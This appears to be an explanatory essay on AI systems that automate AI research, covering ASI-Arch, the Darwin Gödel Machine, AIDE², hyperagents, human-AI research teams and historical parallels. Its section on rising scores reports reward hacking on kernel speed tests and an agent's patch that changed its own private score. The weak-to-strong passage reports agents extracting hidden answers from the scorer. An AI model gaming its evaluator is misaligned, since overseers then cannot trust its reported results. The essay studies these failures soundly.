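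In each round, ASI-Arch takes one parent from the ten best designs so far and four more designs, for variety, from places 11 to 50. It uses its notes on the shortcomings of earlier results to look up the three most relevant library entries. A language model then writes a new design and the code for it. Other checks reject near-copies and faulty code before the system trains a model with 20 million weights on a billion tokens. The score has three equal parts:

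Fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + judge]

The first two terms measure how much the design improves on DeltaNet in prediction error (the loss) and in test results. The S-shaped function σ flattens large gains so that neither measure can dominate. The third term is a language model's score for the design, based on its complexity, efficiency and originality.

The search included 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 designs passed the first stage. The team trained about 150 of these at 340 million weights, and 105 beat the baseline again. The team then trained five designs at 1.3 billion weights. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour). The table shows average accuracy at the largest size.

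| Design | Eight tests used in the search (%) | Six new tests (%) | All 14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2 (designed by people) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-Arch design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Average of the five ASI-Arch designs | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that their best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's margin. Most of that gain came from tests that had guided the search. On the six new tests, the design beat DeltaNet by only 0.25 points. Mamba2 scored below DeltaNet on the new tests, so these tests may be less sensitive to this kind of change.

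In the team's own measurements, the new designs also trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42–99% more memory. Every design trained on the same number of tokens, so the slower ones used more computing time to reach their scores. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a later search, by a team of 16 AI researchers running on GPT-6 Astra, that gives fewer training tokens to designs that need more computation. This makes the comparison fairer for anyone with a fixed computing budget.

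The most useful result for understanding the loop is a breakdown of where ASI-Arch's ideas came from. A language model sorted the components of each design by origin:

| Origin of the idea | All 1,773 designs | Best 105 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| The system's own experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Neither | 10.1% | 6.6% |

Human papers were the largest source of ideas for both the best designs and the rest, but the best designs drew more on the system's own experiments. They also contained fewer ideas that came from neither source. The system mostly recombined and refined what it had read or tested, and its best designs relied mainly on gates and convolutions, which people already used widely.

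The system also turned the patterns in the 105 winners into general rules and used them to modify three other types of network. Accuracy rose by 2.05 points in GLA, a close relative of DeltaNet, but by only 0.35 in Mamba2 and 0.14 in HGRN2.

In another test, the team asked an AI research tool to compile the library of papers. Over the first 120 results, the search's best score was 2.55 with this library and 2.52 with the one people had curated. Two runs with the human library differed by more than that, so the libraries were about equally useful. People didn't have to select the papers, although their ideas were still essential.

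### Searching for better data and training methods

ASI-Evolve, the successor to ASI-Arch, applies the same method to training data and learning algorithms. (Its architecture results come from the same 1,773 experiments as ASI-Arch's.) To improve training data, it wrote rules for cleaning different categories of academic text from the web, which reduced 672 billion tokens to 504 billion. Training a model on every candidate dataset would have taken far too much compute, so a language model graded samples of the text before and after cleaning.

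Xu and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion weights on the original and the cleaned text. Cleaning raised average accuracy on 18 tests from 40.17% to 44.13%. On MMLU, a four-option test of factual knowledge, it raised accuracy from 27.49%, barely better than guessing, to 46.13%. It lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 65.32% to 62.21%.

The system also looked for improvements on GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. GRPO has a model attempt a problem several times, then reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. One of the new algorithms instead compares each attempt with every other attempt and limits how much any one comparison can count. After 300 rounds, ten algorithms beat GRPO in a model with 4 billion weights, but only three clearly improved results in every subject when the team moved to a model with 14 billion.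 The best raised accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 20% to 31.67%, equivalent to solving three or four more problems.

The team removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used a problem that takes much less compute, fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The search started slowly without the library of papers but eventually improved quickly. When the team instead removed the written analysis of each experiment, the search started well and then stalled. In this case, human knowledge mainly helped the search early on, while lessons from its own experiments kept it improving. Each version ran only three times, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds when a single trial takes hours of training.

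### The Darwin Gödel Machine

ASI-Arch improves other networks but not itself, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. The latter system's name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. The agent's language model stayed the same, and only the code around it changed. In each of 80 rounds, a parent agent examined logs of its attempts at programming tasks, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code. The resulting child agent joined the archive only if it ran and could still edit code.

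An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. In a simplified version of this rule, an agent's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has nine children has a weight of 0.05, while one that solves 40% and has one child has a weight of 0.20. The weaker agent is four times as likely to become the next parent because the search has explored it less.

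The best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. Its new practical features included viewing part of a file, replacing a short passage without rewriting everything, and comparing several attempts before choosing one. Two of its ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

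*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) collects the published results of runs that removed or changed one part of the system. The scores given here for Polyglot, a second programming test, come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20 | 14 |
| Full system | 50 | 38 |
| No archive: always edit the latest version | 23 | 14 |
| No self-modification: the first agent makes every change | 39 | 28 |
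| Greedy choice of parents | 39.7 | 30 |

Removing the archive eliminated nearly all the progress, because one bad edit then handicapped every later version. Letting improved agents make the changes mattered less. When the first agent made every change, the system still achieved 19 of the 30 points of improvement on SWE-bench.

The new features worked with more than one language model. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into both harnesses, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. This is encouraging for the loop because improvements to a harness can carry over to the next model. The run took about two weeks and didn't include training a better language model, which would have cost far more.

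### AIDE² and two years of human work

Programming tasks are an indirect measure of skill at AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues measured it more directly in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), using AIDE², a two-loop system built at the company Weco AI. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model, designing an algorithm or improving another agent's harness. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code and keeps the new version if its average result improves. Every version gets the same dollar budget for each task, so it can't score higher by spending more.

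In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 earned by Weco's commercial agent, which people had developed over two years. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat the commercial one.

The two years of human work contributed to the result they are being compared with, because the commercial agent rewrote the code in the outer loop. The first agent was also a simplified version of an earlier Weco product. The eight days therefore show how much further automated search could take the company's existing design, not how quickly AI could have developed it from nothing. In two other complete runs, the outer loop accepted only two rewrites in one and four in the other.

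The search still found useful changes. The first agent always built on its best solution so far and reread its full history every time. The final agent chooses among five general strategies and periodically tries a different one on its best solution. It also reads short summaries, which shortened a typical prompt by a factor of about seven on one benchmark and about 50 on two others. Shorter prompts allow more attempts on the same budget.

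People may find it hard to learn from such an agent, though. One rule it added was meant to avoid solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the team replayed the rule on past runs, they found that it had never changed a decision. Srikanth and colleagues admit that they can't tell which parts of the final agent produce its gains.

### Reproducing known improvements

A 2025 benchmark tests whether agents can reproduce improvements that people have already made, so when an agent's search fails, we know there was a better design to find. The improvements come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a version of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 as quickly as possible. Each record builds on the last, with changes ranging from new training methods to better use of the hardware.

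*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns this history into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent receives the program behind one record and has to match the next record. It may also get a hint, ranging from pseudocode (an outline of the program) to a description like one in a research paper. Comparing results with and without hints separates the skill of having the right idea from the skill of making it work.

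The best agents of mid-2025 struggled even with detailed hints, so a lack of ideas was not their only problem. Later models are far better programmers, so this result is a poor guide to what they can do. Repeating the test on them might not show whether they can learn from the previous record, because the record-setting programs are public and a model trained on them could reproduce the answer from memory.

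### How scores rise without real improvement

A search keeps whatever scores highest, including designs that exploit a flaw in the evaluator. For example, a badly built language model may let information about the next token leak into its input. Its prediction error then falls sharply, though it has learned nothing useful. ASI-Arch discards any design whose error is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that it exploits such a flaw. At the next stage, ASI-Arch changes the later tokens in a text and checks that the network's internal values for the earlier ones stay the same.

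Chance can have a similar effect even when there is no flaw. Suppose 100 designs are equally good, and random error typically shifts each score by about one point. The highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. ASI-Arch's small models answered 500 questions per test, so an average over seven tests could easily be off by 0.8 points. Among the 105 winners, the best design at the small size beat a DeltaNet variant by 4.09 points, but its lead fell to 1.28 in the larger model. The design that did best at the larger size had led by only 0.43 at the small size. Part of the change is probably luck, though some designs may also suit larger models better.

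The usual defence is to keep some test data hidden. In AIDE², the inner agent receives only a public score while it works, and the outer loop scores it on private data. This makes it harder for the agent to tailor a solution to the test. But the outer loop compares dozens of agents on the same private data, so the winner's score may still be partly due to luck. The results on outside benchmarks, which were not used in the selection, are therefore better evidence than the rise from 0.703 to 0.778.

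Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving the intended goal. They asked agents to write faster low-level code for neural networks, using a speed test that ran each piece of code in isolation. They then put the code into real training programs to see whether the speedup remained. The first agent's work counted as reward hacking in 55% of 38 cases, compared with 32% for the final agent and 39% for the commercial one. The search had never selected for less reward hacking, and the team doesn't know which of the rewrites caused the drop.

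Hiding the data is not enough if the agent can affect the scoring. In one AIDE² task, a bug in the private scoring program made every test case fail when any one did. The final agent's code included a patch that prevented this. The team presents this helpful patch as a sign of good behaviour, but it also means that code from the agent could change the agent's own private score. Part of the measured improvement may have come from the patch.

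### Tests of recursive gain

Liu, Feng and colleagues point out in their survey of the field, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), that better designs alone are not evidence for the fourth premise. ASI-Arch found winning designs at a nearly constant rate, about one for every 17 experiments, even as its archive grew. Every winning design had to beat the same human baselines, so winners should have become more frequent if the archive had made the search much more productive.

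The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some indirect evidence of recursive gain, since the system did better when improved agents made the changes. But solving the test tasks and improving the agent are both programming, so the result doesn't show that an agent had learned anything about improvement in general.

Zhang and colleagues designed the *Hyperagents* experiments to separate those skills. A hyperagent has one part that solves tasks and another that rewrites both parts. The researchers first let hyperagents improve at predicting paper acceptances and designing rewards for a simulated robot, then gave them the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. To measure skill at improvement alone, they froze the rewriting part and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader. They ran each version five times, and the table shows the median gain in accuracy.

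| Parts transferred from earlier runs | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 |
| Task-solving part only | 0.10 |
| Rewriting part only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is the clearest published case of a system getting better at making improvements. During the earlier runs, the rewriting part had learned to track scores across generations and to keep notes like those on paper acceptance, and both helped in a new subject. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test, even though people had adapted that system to the earlier tasks.

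The size of the difference is partly due to the starting point. The original grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so one simple correction could have brought a large gain. In a longer test, where the rewriting part could keep changing for 200 rounds, experienced hyperagents reached an accuracy of 0.64 and new ones 0.61, a difference small enough to be chance. Experience saved time but did not clearly lead to a better result. Gains were also smaller when the system started with a good grader designed by people; it raised accuracy from 56.1% to 60.1%.

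AIDE² faced a harder version of the test, because its improver had to beat an agent that was already good. Srikanth and colleagues call this the ignition test. They had the best agent from the first 50 rounds run the outer loop and compared it with the commercial agent that had created it. Each agent ran the loop three times, for 50 rounds each time, starting from the same inner agent. The new agent's runs ended at an average of 0.780 and the commercial agent's at 0.782. The new agent reached roughly its final level after about 20 rounds, compared with about 40 for the commercial agent. It may therefore improve agents twice as fast, but the individual runs varied too much to tell, and further runs were too expensive.

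Both experiments also tested only a single step, from one improver to its successor, while Sunehag's criterion requires a chain of steps. Showing a chain would require the winner of an ignition test to create an agent that beats it in the next test, and so on for several generations.

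## What humans add to the team and what they cost it

Most of the searches in the last section ran without people once they had started. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that developers should instead build AI systems that are good at doing research with people. They expect this to be both faster and safer than trying to remove people from the research.

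Weston and Foerster first argue that working together would speed up progress because people and AI systems have different strengths today. Past breakthroughs tended to combine a new method with new data, as when researchers trained AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. People hit many dead ends before finding each combination, so a stronger partnership should find the next one sooner. AI also usually improves more at a skill when developers deliberately train it, as they have with coding, but its skill at research collaboration has mostly been a by-product. Weston and Foerster propose tests and training data for every part of that collaboration, from defining a problem to working out why an experiment failed.

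Human involvement may make the process safer, because people who take part in each step have more chances to notice a mistake and change course. An autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal with nobody able to correct it.

Weston and Foerster offer no experiments to show that collaboration is faster and safer, and the speed advantage may not last as long as the safety advantage. They expect collaboration to be faster because AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself fully, but they also expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects. Once AI is better at some step, requiring a person to approve it may make the work safer but will probably also make it slower.

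Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called co-improvement a sensible goal in the newsletter *Import AI 437*, but wondered whether its advocates were "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist". He gave no detailed argument there, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which he wrote with Marina Favaro, gives one. When part of a process speeds up, the parts that haven't sped up limit the overall pace, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. As AI gets faster at writing code and running experiments, human decisions take up a growing share of the time. Favaro and Clark still expect progress to accelerate, because each person can direct far more work than before.

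### When a team beats its better member

Co-improvement is the faster route only if a human-AI team does better than AI alone, and experiments on other kinds of work show that it often doesn't. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, teams scored 0.64 higher than people working alone but 0.23 lower than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone.

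Much depended on which partner that was. When people were better than AI, the team beat both of them, by an average of 0.46 over the people. When AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of the AI. One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

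In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are worse at it than the AI overrule it at the wrong times.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, so the same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text and code. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that also included AI alone, they scored 0.35 below whichever of the two did better alone. Three years of progress in AI had not closed the gap. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a job, but this is only a correlation, because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

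Few of these experiments resemble a research project that lasts for months, and comparing a team with its better member leaves out tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone. The experiments still suggest that a person should stop making the final decision on a step once AI is clearly better at it, so a research team needs to know which steps those are.

### Nine agents and two researchers

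Two 2026 projects recorded in some detail who did which part of the work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues used agents to build a model that predicts how human cells respond when researchers turn down a gene.

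| Part of the work | Weak-to-strong project | Virtual-cell campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People |
| Setting the evaluator | People | Contest organisers set the official test; agents built a local substitute |
| Proposing changes | Agents, from broad directions that people assigned | Mostly agents, with some suggestions from people |
| Running experiments | Agents | Agents |
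| Judging results | An automatic score, with checks by people | People and agents |

The weak-to-strong problem is a small-scale version of one that people may face later, which is how to supervise an AI system smarter than they are. A language model with 0.5 billion weights stands in for the human supervisor. It labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and the labels then help to train a stronger model with 4 billion weights. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

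PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak model's performance, *c* is the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels, and *s* is the strong model's performance with the method under test. If *w* is 60% and *c* is 80%, a method with a PGR of 0.23 would bring the strong model to 64.6%, and one with a PGR of 0.97 would bring it to 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

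The agents had several advantages in this comparison. They worked 800 hours in total, while two people could work at most 336 hours in a week, even without sleeping. The people tuned existing methods, but the agents could invent new ones and had the people's code to start from. Even so, the agents did much of the work that researchers normally consider their own. They proposed hypotheses, designed tests that needed few resources and dropped the hypotheses that failed. Several agents succeeded in directions that the human team had expected to fail.

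The most useful human guidance was to give each agent a different broad direction to start from, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the two researchers. More detailed guidance did harm in early trials. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents with no prescribed steps, because they couldn't stop to test a doubtful assumption before building on it.

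People had a harder time with the evaluator. On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor. On a coding task that asked whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs. Agents also extracted hidden answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to remove such loopholes, but none of them had predicted these. They disqualified the entries and used only the chat task for the main search.

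The researchers also checked whether the winning methods worked elsewhere, which the agents' score did not measure. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The shorter account calls the method they tried the agents' most effective, but the full report gives it a PGR of only 0.78, so the trial does not show whether the best method would have done better.

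Wen and colleagues question how much human "research taste", the ability to sense which ideas will work, matters when agents can easily try a wide range of ideas. Their project supports this doubt for problems where every attempt gets a quick and reliable score. On other problems, it matters more who chooses the next step.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has compared the choices of researchers and models. It examined sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it identified a moment when the researcher took an unhelpful direction and later corrected course. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, with access to the rest of the session, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better.

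There were 129 such moments. Anthropic's best model of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. A score above 50% therefore doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than the researcher. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and there the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time.

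Together, the two results roughly show how much the selection matters. Suppose that every decision a researcher makes in a session is either a detour or a strong moment, and that a model wins 64% of the comparisons at detours and 20% at strong moments. If one decision in five is a detour, the model wins about 29% of all comparisons. It would win half only if more than two thirds of the decisions were detours.

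The judge also compared proposals only on paper, so some of the model's suggestions that looked good might have failed if anyone had carried them out. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models faced the same moments. It suggests that models are becoming more useful as a second opinion when a researcher is stuck. But researchers benefit only if they can tell which suggestions to accept, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that people find this hard when the AI is better at the task than they are.

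### A month of steering

The virtual-cell campaign shows human judgment in more detail because Wang and colleagues kept every message their researcher sent. They entered the Virtual Cell Challenge 2026, a contest to predict how unfamiliar lines of human cells respond to turning down each of 300 genes. The official grader averaged six measures and accepted only two submissions a day, so agents ran most of their experiments against a local test meant to imitate it.

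The human team consisted of one researcher and the developers of the search software. The researcher gave instructions in conversation to an assistant running on Claude Opus 5, and the assistant managed the search. In 34 days, the system ran 4,550 experiments and made 47 official submissions, and the official score rose from 0.1041 to 0.2342. The final entry placed 123rd of 1,458 teams on the main leaderboard and 102nd of 807 in a blind test on new cell lines. The project cost about $7,700.

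| Day | What people did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told the system to choose models with its own tests and submit only promising ones | The assistant built a local test that followed the official score far better |
| 4–5 | Switched to new search software, then removed its fixed rounds | 0.1323 on day 5 |
| 5 | Pointed out that one of the six measures was always zero | 0.1787 on day 9 |
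| 12 | Asked for wider reading after two days without progress | 0.1934 on day 16 |
| 21 | Made it a rule to use both daily submissions; let agents work without waiting for each other | Official results doubled to two a day; 0.2170 on day 22 |
| 26 | Said that the system could add new datasets | Agents added six, which produced about 60% of the gain on day 28 |
| By 28 | Asked for a simulation of the final blind test | 0.2344 on day 31, the highest score |
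| 28 | Suggested a particular published method | It passed the local tests, then lowered the official score by 0.0054 |

The message on day 5 led to the largest gain of the campaign. It concerned an official measure that compared the predicted size of a cell's response with the real size and gave zero for any error above a certain limit. Every entry's error was above the limit, so a slightly better prediction scored the same as a worse one. After the researcher noticed the zeros, the assistant made reducing the raw error a separate goal, and the agents began to lower it before the official measure improved.

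In the reading that began on day 12, the AI assistant studied the grader's public code and found that the predictions understated the differences between genes. The first correction improved the official score but lowered the local one. The assistant traced this disagreement to the local cell measurements, which were much less noisy than the contest's, and discarded some of the local data to match the contest's noise level. The correlation between local and official scores had been 0.24 for the first local test and 0.79 for the second, and it rose to 0.88 after this change.

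Wang and colleagues conclude that the researcher helped more by interpreting official results than by suggesting methods. The record supports this, but they ran only one campaign, with no comparison run without the researcher. The agents might have noticed the zeros themselves a few days later. The researcher also had little experience in the field, and an expert might have suggested better methods.

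Human control also slowed the search. For a week after day 9, the system received only one official result, partly because the researcher still had to approve each submission. The agents held candidates back until one looked clearly better. From day 21, the assistant launched new runs without approval and the agents stopped waiting for one another. The search then ran 96% of the time, up from 76%, though other technical repairs also contributed.

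People didn't need to give much attention at any one time. The researcher sent 302 messages and used 178 of them to steer the work. Those 178 had a median length of 10 words. In the largest group, 42 messages, the researcher asked for changes to the system itself. Nearly three quarters of the running time fell in stretches of more than six hours without a message. In the longest stretch, about 21 hours, the agents combined four improvements into a new best entry.

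But the system didn't learn to work without the steering. Once the researcher had stated a clear rule, such as never submitting an entry unless asked, the system followed it for the rest of the campaign. It didn't carry over judgments about how to use time and computing power as reliably. The researcher asked it 14 times to use idle chips, four of them after the assistant had built a tool for that purpose, and about 13 times to keep exploring after a success.

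Each 0.01 of improvement took about 11.5 steering messages and $170 early in the campaign, and about 19.1 messages and $1,080 at the end. Wang and colleagues call the process recursive because people and agents kept improving the tools they used to make improvements, such as the local test. The better tools helped, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of the task. The original tools might have done even worse at that stage, but we can't tell from a single campaign.

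### Whether people improve too

Weston and Foerster want people to become better researchers as AI improves. Board games offer the best data on whether people learn from AI, because experts have played against strong programs for years and every move is recorded.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a program stronger than any person to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the best alternative. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other strong programs became available.

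Players also got better at playing novel moves. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that made it differ from every earlier game on record. Before AlphaGo, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, but afterwards they scored only 0.09 lower. Novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

Professionals seem to have improved by learning something more general than the program's favourite moves. To test whether they had only memorised those moves, the researchers looked at situations where memory would be of little use. About 60% of human moves differed from the program's first choice, and these improved as well. So did moves 21 to 50, when nearly every game has reached a position that neither player has seen before.

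It is less clear how much of this was due to AlphaGo. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games. Players began to accept positions with more of this dependence after about 2008, when weaker programs were already available, and the trend peaked between 2016 and 2019. Humans still make more errors as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* found that the burst of change in openings after AlphaGo was brief and modest by historical standards.

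Players in those studies had to work out for themselves what there was to learn from the programs. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract knowledge from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and teach it to people. They looked for patterns in its internal values that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero improve, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed patterns that they could explain equally well using human games.

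Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining patterns. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same patterns.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

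Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a square where it provoked a pawn advance, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn advance exposed the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later.

Grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 patterns, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2. The study had no comparison group, and the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. Still, the result suggests that experts can learn from an AI system even when nobody can put its ideas into words.

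The benefit depends on how people use the AI. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) followed online chess players who could ask a program to analyse their games against computer opponents. Players who analysed their losses went on to play more accurately against people, but those who analysed their wins did not. *Computers and chess masters* found gains among top juniors in the 1990s, when strong chess programs spread, but called the evidence largely circumstantial.

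Go and chess players can use a program to find out within seconds how good a move was, while an AI researcher may wait weeks to find out whether a design decision was right, and even then can't be sure which decision mattered. None of these studies measured whether researchers get better at designing AI by working with it. If they do, they will need to learn quickly, because the AI they are learning from changes every few months.

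### When people can't review everything

People can learn from AI's work only if they have time to study it. Anthropic reports that human review became a new bottleneck as Claude came to write most of the company's code, and that staff had far more new ideas, tools and simulations than they could pursue. This is the company's account of its own experience, and it gives no figures for the delay.

At a hypothetical company where engineers can review 100 changes a day and agents submit 150, 1,000 changes are waiting after 20 working days, and a new one has to wait another ten days. Faster agents would only lengthen the queue. The company can slow the agents down, or its engineers can read less of what the agents produce.

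Anthropic has added an automated reviewer, a Claude model that checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Its engineers had missed these bugs, so the reviewer clearly helps, but it would have missed the rest. Anthropic doesn't say how often the reviewer raises false alarms, which also take up engineers' time.

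Vaccaro and colleagues faced the same problem in their own research. For *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents screened the titles and abstracts of 15,495 papers, selected 2,403 for a closer look and extracted 1,955 results from those that qualified. The three researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. They used an agent from a different model family to check more, but warn that different models may make similar mistakes. A second AI reviewer is therefore a weaker safeguard than a second independent person, unless the two AIs make different mistakes.

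So far, understanding a result usually takes less work than finding it. Wen and colleagues say that they spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. A team could therefore become more productive even if people insist on understanding everything important. But this advantage depends on the agents producing work that people can follow. People could follow FunSearch's short programs, but Weco's developers couldn't tell which parts of their final research agent made it better.

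Wen and colleagues expect agents to produce more ideas that are hard for people to understand if developers reward agents only for results. People could still use such an idea wherever a reliable test showed that it worked, but they would find it harder to predict when it might fail or to apply its principle to a different design. Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to make their work easier for people to understand.

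## Historical cases of building on earlier designs

Engineers were improving machines they didn't fully understand long before AI agents produced designs that people struggled to explain. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory of heat to calculate the most work a steam engine could get from a given amount of coal. The best engines in Cornwall, in south-west England, were already doing almost twice as much. Their builders had achieved this by comparing earlier engines and copying whatever worked.

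Cases like this one show how much people can improve designs by studying earlier ones, and whether the work speeds up as the designs improve. The comparison below covers what each group inherited, who studied it, how fast performance grew, and what slowed or ended the growth.

### Cornish steam engines

Cornwall's copper and tin mines flooded constantly, and the steam engines that drained them burned expensive coal shipped from Wales. Engineers therefore rated an engine by its duty, the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot with one bushel of coal.

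James Watt's engine had raised the duty from 10 million at most to about 26 million, but Nuvolari argues in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001) that Watt's patent then held up further progress. Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, charged the mines a third of their fuel savings and refused to license the invention to Cornish engineers who wanted to improve it. When the patent expired in 1800, the mine owners were glad to stop paying and neglected their engines. The average duty was about 17 million in 1798, according to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, and still only 19.3 million in 1812.

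In 1811 a group of mine managers began to publish a monthly report on the engines. *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which took its name from its first compiler, Joel Lean, listed each engine's design, operating methods and duty. A year later, the engineer Richard Trevithick built an engine that used steam at high pressure. He didn't patent it, and others adopted its layout as their starting point. The Lean family later compiled the results:

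| Year | Engines reported | Average duty (millions) | Best engine (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 29 | 19.5 | 26.4 |
| 1820 | 46 | 28.7 | 41.3 |
| 1826 | 51 | 30.5 | 45.2 |
| 1834 | 52 | 47.8 | 90.9 |
| 1838 | 61 | 48.7 | 84.2 |

The average rose by 3.7% a year over these 25 years, fast enough to double in 19 years. But the growth came in two bursts of nearly 6% a year, from 1813 to 1820 and from 1826 to 1834, each followed by several years of little progress.

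The rise came from several changes rather than a single invention. Engineers raised the steam pressure and cut off the supply earlier in each stroke, so that the steam did more of its work by expanding. They also enlarged the boilers, reduced heat loss and improved the pumps. William Pole, who wrote a treatise on the engine in 1844, found the changes so gradual that he could hardly say who had made which.

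The *Reporter* served much the same purpose as the archive in an AI search. It also gave engineers a reason to take part, because mines hired them for one job at a time and a high published duty was good advertising. Many investors owned shares in several mines, so they benefited when engines improved across the county. Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4% in the period up to 1812 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852, a period when its engineers led the field.

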